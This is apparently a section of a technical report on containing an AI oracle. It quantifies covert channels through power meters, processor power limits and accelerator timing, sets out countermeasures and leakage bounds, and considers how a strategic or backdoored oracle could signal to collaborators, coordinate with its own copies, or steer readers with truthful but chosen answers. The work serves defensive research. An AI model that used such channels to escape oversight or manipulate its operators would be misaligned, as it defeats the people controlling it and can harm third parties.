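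Wolf and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of 7.63 bits per second, but operators can't rely on this figure as a limit because it assumes a particular receiver. That receiver examines the signal in stretches of 1.3 seconds, each sharing 90 per cent of its data with the one before, and a different receiver might do better or worse. Under the Shannon–Hartley formula, a band 5 kilohertz wide could carry up to 5,000 bits per second if signal and noise were equally strong (own calculation). MIRI reports that software elsewhere has already sent 1,000 bits per second over a power line.

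### Meters and power controls inside the processor

Many processors measure their own power use so that they don't overheat. Until 2020, any program on a Linux computer with a recent Intel processor could read these measurements. Lipp and colleagues used them to distinguish between instructions that another program was running, and even to tell how many bits of a number were set to 1. They recovered encryption keys from the Linux kernel and from an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system isn't supposed to access. This took 26 hours on a quiet system and 277 hours under realistic conditions. An attacker who controlled the operating system could recover another type of key within 100 minutes.

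A program that deliberately signalled through the same meter reached 18.7 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about 14 seconds (own calculation).

According to Cyware, a security news service, Intel and AMD both issued updates in response. Ordinary programs can be denied access to the meter, but Lipp and colleagues say it is much harder to protect an enclave from someone who controls the whole machine. An oracle's operators do control the machine, so their main concern is where the readings go. Data centres often log power use and send it to monitoring software elsewhere, which would carry the signal past the oracle's walls and filters. The oracle shouldn't have access to the meter either. One of the readings changed every 50 microseconds, so a program without a clock could use it as one (own inference).

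A processor's power limit can also carry signals inward. In *POWERT Channels*, Khatamifard, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran two programs on different cores of a laptop processor. When one program worked hard, the processor slowed the other by about 2.5 per cent to stay within its power limit. The second program could receive up to about 91 bits per second by measuring its own speed. The calculated ceiling was 1,000 bits per second. With two receiving programs running at once, the better one reached 121.6 bits per second. An oracle on a shared processor could learn about other programs this way if it had a clock.

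Power-saving features can also leak information about an AI model. Some Intel server processors contain AMX, a unit for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. The processor shuts the unit down in stages while it is idle, and the first multiplication after a long pause can take 20,000 clock cycles longer than usual. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that a program on the same processor core could time its own multiplications to work out whether a neural network had just used the unit.

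This revealed several things about the model and its data:

| What the attacker inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether an image network stopped early because it was already confident | 99.72% |
| Which of two subnetworks handled an input, if their depths differed by at least 8 layers | 100% |
| The same, if their depths differed by 4 layers | 82% |
| The same, if their depths differed by 2 layers | 46% |
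| Whether an input was in the model's training data | 81% |

The last result is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so they stop early more often on those examples. The test correctly identified 78 per cent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others. If half the candidates came from the training data, the test reveals about 0.3 bits of information per candidate (own calculation).

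Kalyanapu and colleagues built small models for these tests, one of them trained on only 784 sentences, so the figures may not hold for large models. The attacker also has to run a program on the same core as the model, which would be impossible if the oracle had the machine to itself. Lenovo released an update in 2024 that blocks the most serious versions of the attack on its servers.

Keeping the unit permanently awake removes the timing difference but uses up to 12 per cent more power. Leaving it permanently in a deep sleep state saves that power but makes programs 35 per cent slower. A state in between uses 8.1 per cent more power and makes programs take 2.5 per cent longer. If the operating system instead resets the unit whenever it switches between programs, the overhead is below 2 per cent when there are fewer than ten switches a second.

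### What the electricity meter shows

Somebody who sees only the meter readings gets far less detail, and the limit on what they can learn is easy to calculate. If a meter is accurate to one part in 10,000, it has about 10,000 distinguishable readings, so each reading carries at most

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

A meter that reports every 15 minutes gives 96 readings a day, which can carry at most about 1,276 bits (own calculation). The oracle could send a 256-bit key in 20 readings, or five hours. In about 30 hours, the meter could carry as much information as a thousand answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

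To reach this limit, the oracle would have to control its energy use over the meter's whole range with an accuracy of one part in 10,000. The operators can't count on it being less skilful than that, but they can ask for a different meter or tariff. For a machine that draws at most 1,000 watts, the yearly limits would be as follows (own calculation):

| What the electricity company sees | Bits per reading | Bits per year |
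|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes, to one part in 10,000 | 13.3 | 466,000 |
| Every 15 minutes, to one part in 100 | 6.6 | 233,000 |
| Once a day, to one part in 10,000 | 13.3 | 4,850 |
| Once a month, in whole kilowatt-hours | 9.5 | 114 |
| A fixed fee, with no meter | 0 | 0 |

Making the readings a hundred times less accurate only halves the leak, because the number of bits in each reading depends on the logarithm of the number of possible values. Taking readings less often works much better. At one reading a month, a 256-bit key would take more than two years to leak.

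The monthly bill carries about as much information as Lampson thought a bill with a restricted form could leak. The fixed fee corresponds to his rule of masking, since the customer knows the price before the program runs. The operators would have to pay whatever the electricity company charges for the risk that they will use more than expected, and make sure that the company really doesn't measure their use. A modern meter can take readings far more often than the bill shows, and anyone who can reach the cable can attach a better instrument.

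Delaying the power readings doesn't reduce the number of bits they carry, but it can help contain a counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing from a signal that arrives after the automatic system has measured the outcome.

Operators could also hide the oracle's energy use in the bill for a whole building. Suppose the average draw of the building's other equipment varies unpredictably by about 10 kilowatts from one reading to the next. An oracle that can vary its own draw by one kilowatt could then send less than 0.002 bits per reading, or about 63 bits a year (own calculation). But an outside party who knows how much the other equipment used can subtract it, and other users of the building may be able to measure the oracle's signal in the wiring. A private supply would keep those users off the oracle's wiring, but its energy use would then be metered separately.

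### Filters and smoothing

A filter on the power cable blocks fast changes in the current and lets slow ones through. It has to pass the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz, or the machine would get no power. The signals that Wolf and colleagues measured are much faster, at around 10 kilohertz and 30 to 35 kilohertz, so a suitable filter could remove them. Many ordinary filters would barely weaken them, however, because their makers design them to meet interference rules that mostly start at 150 kilohertz.

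A filter reduces the cable's capacity roughly in proportion to the range of frequencies it removes. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, a cable that passes frequencies up to 50 kilohertz can carry about 500,000 bits per second. A filter that blocks everything above 100 hertz lowers the limit to about 1,000 bits per second, or 86 million bits a day (own calculation). To get a signal through the filter, the oracle would only have to vary its load more slowly. Filters for large currents are also expensive.

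To block slower changes, operators need to store energy near the machine and refill the store at a steady rate. Few other measures would reduce the leak as much for so little money. Smoothing a change of 500 watts for one second takes 500 joules, which large capacitors can hold. Smoothing it for 100 seconds takes about 14 watt-hours, less than a laptop battery holds. If the stored energy removed all changes faster than 0.01 hertz, the limit would fall from 1,000 bits per second to 0.1, or about 8,600 bits a day (own calculation).

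Ordinary backup batteries don't smooth the load, because they supply the machine only when the mains fails. The operators would need a charger whose current doesn't depend on what the machine is doing. Storage also can't hide a lasting change in the load. If the oracle draws 500 watts more for a whole day, it uses an extra 12 kilowatt-hours, and a battery that can't supply that much will run out before the day ends. The charger then has to draw more from the mains, and anyone watching the mains supply can tell that the oracle has been busy.

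### Holding the power constant

Operators can hide lasting changes in the oracle's power draw by wasting energy. A controller measures the draw and sends current through a resistor to bring the total up to a fixed level. This is Lampson's enforcement applied to electricity. If a machine can draw up to 1,000 watts but averages 600, the resistor wastes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or $530 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (own example). That cost is trivial for one machine but not for a data centre with thousands.

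The controller has to be fast and accurate. One that takes a thousandth of a second to react can't cancel a signal at 30 kilohertz, so the operators would still need a filter. If it holds the total constant to within 1 per cent of the maximum, a meter accurate to one part in 10,000 still has about 100 possible readings, so the limit only falls from 1,276 bits a day to 638. Even if the remaining variation is smaller than the meter can resolve, the total could land on either side of a rounding boundary, so each reading could still carry up to one bit, or 96 bits a day (own calculation). The oracle might struggle to use that bit, but the operators would have to include it in their leakage budget.

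Instead of using a resistor, the operators could keep the processor fully occupied by running dummy calculations whenever the oracle is idle. Khatamifard and colleagues found that their channel on the laptop stopped working when all four cores were busy, because the sender could no longer noticeably change the available power. The dummy work wears out hardware, and the operators have to control it themselves, or the oracle could use it to signal.

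A fixed workload removes only the large differences between working and resting. The current still depends on the numbers in the calculation, and Kocher and colleagues used this dependence to extract cryptographic keys. Models that use only some of their subnetworks for each input would also have to run all of them for every input, as they would under encryption. For a model that normally uses 2 of 16, this can take up to eight times as long. Kalyanapu and colleagues add that padding a program with dummy work doesn't necessarily hide the delay when a unit in sleep mode turns back on.

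### Running from a battery

For short sessions, operators could run the oracle on a battery disconnected from the mains. They would charge the battery, unplug it, run the oracle, and switch the oracle off before plugging the battery in again. No current would flow between the oracle and the building's wiring during the session, so that path would have zero capacity however the oracle varied its power draw.

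Recharging the battery would reveal how much energy the session used. If somebody can measure that amount to one part in 10,000, it can carry up to 13.3 bits per session. The operators can prevent this leak by draining the battery through a resistor to the same level before each recharge, though this wastes energy (own inference).

The operators would have to treat the cooling in the same way. A machine that draws 1,000 watts gives off twice as much heat as one that draws 500, and an air conditioner on the mains would use more power to remove it. Anyone reading the air conditioner's meter could then follow the oracle's power use with some delay. A resistor in the same room would help if it kept the total heat constant while the oracle was running.

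The size of the battery limits this approach. A 1,000-watt machine needs one kilowatt-hour to run for an hour, which a portable battery can supply. A rack of AI hardware that draws 100 kilowatts would need 2,400 kilowatt-hours to run for a day, the combined capacity of 32 electric car batteries of 75 kilowatt-hours each (own calculation).

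## Whether a limit on leaked bits limits the harm

Suppose the operators have shielded the room, steadied the power supply and arranged for answers to be released at fixed times, and they expect no more than 20 bits to leak over the oracle's working life. Those bits would be almost worthless to an outsider who wants a long encryption key, but they could answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and an outsider may want the answer to only one.

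### The guessing bound

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much programs leak, have a theorem that covers both cases. It uses a measure that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009. He defined a secret's vulnerability, V, as the probability that an observer who makes the best possible guess gets it right in one try. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces his definitions. If b bits leak, the new vulnerability V′ satisfies

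V′ ≤ 2ᵇ V

The b leaked bits can take 2ᵇ different values, and for each value the observer has one best guess. Before the leak, that guess was right with probability at most V, so the chance that this value appears and the guess is also right can't exceed V. Adding up these chances over all 2ᵇ values shows that the observer's chance of guessing right after the leak is at most 2ᵇ V.

An observer has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of guessing a random 256-bit key in one try. A leak of 20 bits multiplies this chance by about a million, to 2⁻²³⁶, or 9 × 10⁻⁷². Making m guesses multiplies it by at most m. Someone who tried a trillion keys per second for ten billion years would therefore have at most a 3 × 10⁻⁴² chance of finding the key (own calculation).

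If a yes-or-no fact has equally likely answers, an observer has a ½ chance of guessing it correctly in one try, which is called its vulnerability. One leaked bit can double that chance to 1.

Such limits can protect real keys. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) proved limits on how much an attacker can learn by timing a cipher that uses blinding, a technique that randomizes each number before the secret key acts on it. These limits directly cap the attacker's probability of guessing the key in one try.

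Operators can apply the bound without knowing what the observer is looking for. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, proved that the bound holds for any fact that depends on the secret, even if the observer decides which fact to guess after seeing the leak. It also holds if the observer needs only an approximate answer.

The bound also covers what the observer gains from a guess. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) described an observer's aims by giving each guess a value. A guess can have a high value if it gets one property of the secret right or comes close to the secret. A leak of b bits multiplies the expected gain by at most 2ᵇ. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), some observer and some secret always reach this limit, so nobody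 can tighten it without knowing more about the observer and the secret.

A limit on an observer's gain still doesn't limit the harm to the victim. The limit assumes that gains are never negative, but a real observer can lose by acting on a wrong guess. Suppose a burglar thinks that a safe is equally likely to hold $1 million or nothing, and that breaking into an empty one would cost the equivalent of $2 million in prison time, so the burglar stays at home. One leaked bit that reveals whether the safe is full only doubles the burglar's chance of guessing correctly, from 50% to 100%. But the burglar now breaks in whenever the safe is full, and the owner's expected loss rises from zero to $500,000 (own example).

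### Why the average can mislead

The theorem applies directly to the limit of n log₂ k bits on the permitted answers, because that limit comes from counting possible outputs. It may not hold for a limit on mutual information, because mutual information is an average.

Smith showed this with two short programs, applied here to a 256-bit key. The first outputs the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs the number 1. It therefore reveals the entire key one time in eight, even though the mutual information is only about 32.2 bits, which seems to leave seven-eighths of the key secret. The second program always outputs the last 33 bits. Its mutual information is slightly higher, but an observer has only a 2⁻²²³ chance of guessing the key.

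Issa and colleagues therefore use a measure called maximal leakage, which is never smaller than the mutual information:

L = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

L is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all possible observations y, where each term is the highest probability with which any secret x produces y. The GSMem radio experiment sent 1,000 bits per second, and 38 per cent arrived wrong. The highest probability for either value of a received bit is therefore 0.62, so the sum is 1.24 and L = log₂ 1.24, or 0.31 bits per bit sent. That is 310 bits per second, about seven times the Shannon capacity of 42 (own calculation).

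The capacity limits what a receiver can learn reliably, whereas the maximal leakage also limits how much the leak can improve a guess that is still unlikely to be right. Operators who cannot accept even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a master key should use the maximal leakage, the larger figure.

Issa and colleagues found that adding independent noise, such as a random delay to each message, is generally worse at limiting leaks, by their measure, than rounding the signal to a few coarse levels. This is another reason to release answers at fixed times.

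The number of samples needed to estimate a leak from tests grows without limit as the rarest secret becomes rarer. An oracle that signalled only when asked one unusual question could therefore pass a long series of tests without emitting anything suspicious (own inference).

### How long different things take to leak

The same channel can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the kind of secret it leaks. The following times are this report's own calculations and assume an error-free channel, a page of 3,000 characters, and a model with 70 billion parameters, with each character and parameter taking 8 bits.

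| What leaks | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second | At 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| A page of text | 24,000 | 6.7 hours | 4 minutes | 4.8 seconds |
| The model's weights | 560 billion | 17,700 years | 177 years | 3.5 years |

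MIRI likewise calculates that leaking the weights would take over three years at 5,000 bits per second, roughly the rate its proposal for monitoring data centres allows. But the same channel could instead carry 18,000 pages of text a day, or 23 million pages in the time it would take to leak the weights (own calculation).

To prevent a complete leak for ten years, the operators can allow about 1,770 bits per second for the weights, one bit every 3.7 hours for a single page, and one bit every two weeks for a key. For the yes-or-no fact, they have to keep the ten-year total below one bit (own calculation).

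If half of a key's bits leak, the remaining half is still far too long to guess, whereas half a page gives away roughly half of what the page contains. A sender that can choose its words could also send a summary instead of the page. At one bit per second, a summary of 100 characters would take 13 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for the full text (own calculation).

### Spending the last bit on the worst fact

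Schroeder de Witt's note on strategic confinement considers the extreme case of this. It starts from Lampson's example of a service that might leak a customer's data to the service's owner through the bill. Nothing makes an ordinary program leak the most damaging part of the data, so it is as likely to leak an arbitrary fragment as the customer's credit score.

He then supposes that the service and the owner's program can both reason and know many of the same things about the world. This gives them Schelling points, choices that people who can't communicate expect each other to make. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock. Similarly, the owner's program can expect the service to send the credit score, and the service can expect the program to read the signal that way. They agree on which fact to send without using the channel, so the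 channel has to carry only the fact's value. If the only question is whether the customer will default on a loan, one bit may be enough.

The limit on capacity still holds in this case. Schroeder de Witt denies only that a small leak implies small harm. He answers the objection that this is just data compression by saying that the danger lies in what the agents choose to preserve.

He accepts that researchers in quantitative information flow already weigh a leak by its value to an adversary. But he says their models fix this value in advance, whereas strategic agents can pick whichever fact does the most damage. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because the bound of Issa and colleagues covers every fact, including one chosen afterwards. Strategic agents can't beat the bound, but they can look for a fact where doubling the observer's chances of guessing correctly is enough to do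 harm.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions also holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

When the damage is spread over many bits, as it is with a model's weights, an ordinary limit on capacity often keeps the total leak below the secret's entropy. That isn't enough to protect a yes-or-no fact. A leak of 0.53 bits is less than the fact's one bit of entropy, but it can let the receiver guess right 90 per cent of the time. To hold the receiver to 51 per cent, the operators would have to keep the total below about 0.0003 bits. Rare facts are even harder to protect. A fact that is true in one case out of a thousand has an entropy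 of only 0.011 bits, and an oracle could reveal it completely by staying silent unless it was true (own calculation). Schroeder de Witt concludes that against a strategic sender, operators would have to remove the channel for such facts, because reducing it is not enough.

The condition that the sender is not strategic also offers less protection than it seems to, because the observer can choose which fact to look for. In the *Whisper Leak* tests, the researchers picked the topic to look for, and the chatbots weren't trying to reveal it. An honest oracle can leak a damaging fact in the same way if that fact happens to affect its timing or power use. A strategic oracle is more dangerous because it can make any fact it knows affect them.

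### Whether a better overseer helps

More capable AI could also help the people guarding the channel. A better monitor can interpret messages more accurately, test systems more thoroughly and find hidden channels more reliably. Schroeder de Witt agrees that both sides gain, but argues that they gain unequally. Agents can disguise their messages so that the monitor misreads them. They can authenticate one another, so an overseer can no longer expose a hidden channel by posing as a partner. If the overseer narrows the channel, they can choose to send a fact that takes fewer bits. He concludes that greater capability mostly helps the overseer limit information, while it helps the agents turn whatever still gets through into harm.

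This argument is plausible for networks of AI agents that exchange long messages all day, but weaker for an oracle. The methods he cites for hiding messages undetectably need a channel with enough natural variety, which a one-word answer doesn't have. He also acknowledges that none of these methods has a principled guarantee against a monitor that alters messages in transit.

Authentication also requires bits. A 20-bit tag that only the sender could compute would leave a forger one chance in a million, but a single bit can't carry any proof of its source. The operators could exploit this by sending false signals. If they flipped a one-bit signal at random half the time, the receiver would learn nothing from it (own inference). This would be easier to do with changes in power use than with answers, since flipped answers would be useless to the operators too.

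### Who would receive an oracle's signal

Lampson's service has a partner by design, because its owner is waiting for the bill. An oracle may have nobody waiting.

The closest equivalent is a person who tampered with the oracle during its training. A dishonest engineer could train the model to draw more power whenever the answer to a certain kind of question is yes, and then monitor the building's power supply. The engineer and the oracle would share a code, and resetting the oracle wouldn't erase it, because the code is in the weights. The strategic argument applies in full even if the model is not very intelligent, since the engineer has done the strategic thinking.

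Suppose a central bank asks such an oracle whether a large commercial bank is insolvent. The engineer would need only one leaked bit to know whether to bet against the bank's shares, and a rumour based on that bit could start a run. The central bank could keep to a leakage budget of two bits and still cause a financial crisis (own example).

The receiver could also be another AI. Two copies of the same model have learned the same associations, so each could work out which fact the other would choose. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models reliably converged on the same conventions in coordination games. He adds that preliminary work suggests success depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. An oracle that resets after each question and receives no replies can't build up a convention through repeated contact, but it keeps whatever it learned in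 training. A commercial model with millions of copies outside would therefore be riskier than one that exists only in the operators' building (own inference). The outside copy would still need an instrument close enough to pick up the signal, and a reason to look at the readings.

A stranger with a radio receiver has no prearranged code with the oracle, so the oracle would have to indicate which fact it was reporting as well as the fact's value. Identifying one of a million candidate facts takes about 20 extra bits if both sides have the same numbered list. Without a list, the oracle could spell out a 100-character sentence, which takes 800 bits in a standard text code (own calculation). The lack of a prearranged code therefore matters a great deal if the leak is limited to ten bits, but hardly at all if the limit is ten thousand, provided that the stranger notices the signal and recognizes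 the text code.

A leaked signal does no harm if nobody receives it, however many bits it contains. But operators can't easily establish that nobody will, because somebody might record the building's emissions for another purpose and decode them years later. Operators can, however, make the leaked facts less valuable. For example, the central bank could commit to publishing its finding at noon the next day, after which the engineer's bit would be worth nothing.

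Without a cooperating receiver, an eavesdropper can still pick up whatever the hardware emits. The guessing bound applies to the eavesdropper too. It protects the operators' keys well but does little to protect secrets with yes-or-no answers.

### Answers that steer their readers

The people who read the permitted answers are far easier to reach than any of these receivers. They read attentively, understand the language, and asked the question because they intend to act on the reply. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle can steer such readers through the open content of its answers, with no hidden message.

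Suppose a government asks an oracle whether a rival could build a certain weapon within a year, and the oracle truthfully answers "yes". The government starts a crash programme to build the weapon first, the rival finds out and does the same, and both end up less safe than before (own example). The answer contained one bit, and no monitor could have found anything wrong with it, so an oracle with the goal of starting an arms race could have done so without lying.

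The guessing bound can't limit this kind of harm, because it concerns how well an observer can guess a secret, and here the operators were supposed to learn the answer. The damage one bit can do depends on what its readers do with it. For example, a wrong "yes" to "Is this reactor safe to restart?" could kill thousands of people if the operators act on it.

A limit on bits is still useful, because it limits how many outcomes the oracle can choose among. If the operators decide in advance what they will do after each possible series of answers, then b bits can lead them to at most 2ᵇ courses of action. Five questions with three possible answers each give 243 series. A committee could check what would happen if a malicious oracle chose each one, and refuse to ask the questions if any outcome was unacceptable. For a thousand such questions, the number of series has 478 digits (own calculation),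 so nobody could check them all, and this safeguard works only if the oracle answers few questions.

The method also depends on the operators keeping to their plan. If an answer leads them to do something they hadn't considered, they won't have checked the outcome. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" is less likely to do this than a page of argument, but a surprising "yes" could still do it by causing panic.

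Schroeder de Witt likewise wants security arguments to cover which actions remain possible after some communication gets through, and how bad the worst of them could be. Operators can work this out for their own decisions but not for those of an eavesdropper whose plans they don't know, so they have to keep the limit on hidden signals much lower than the limit on the answers they read themselves.
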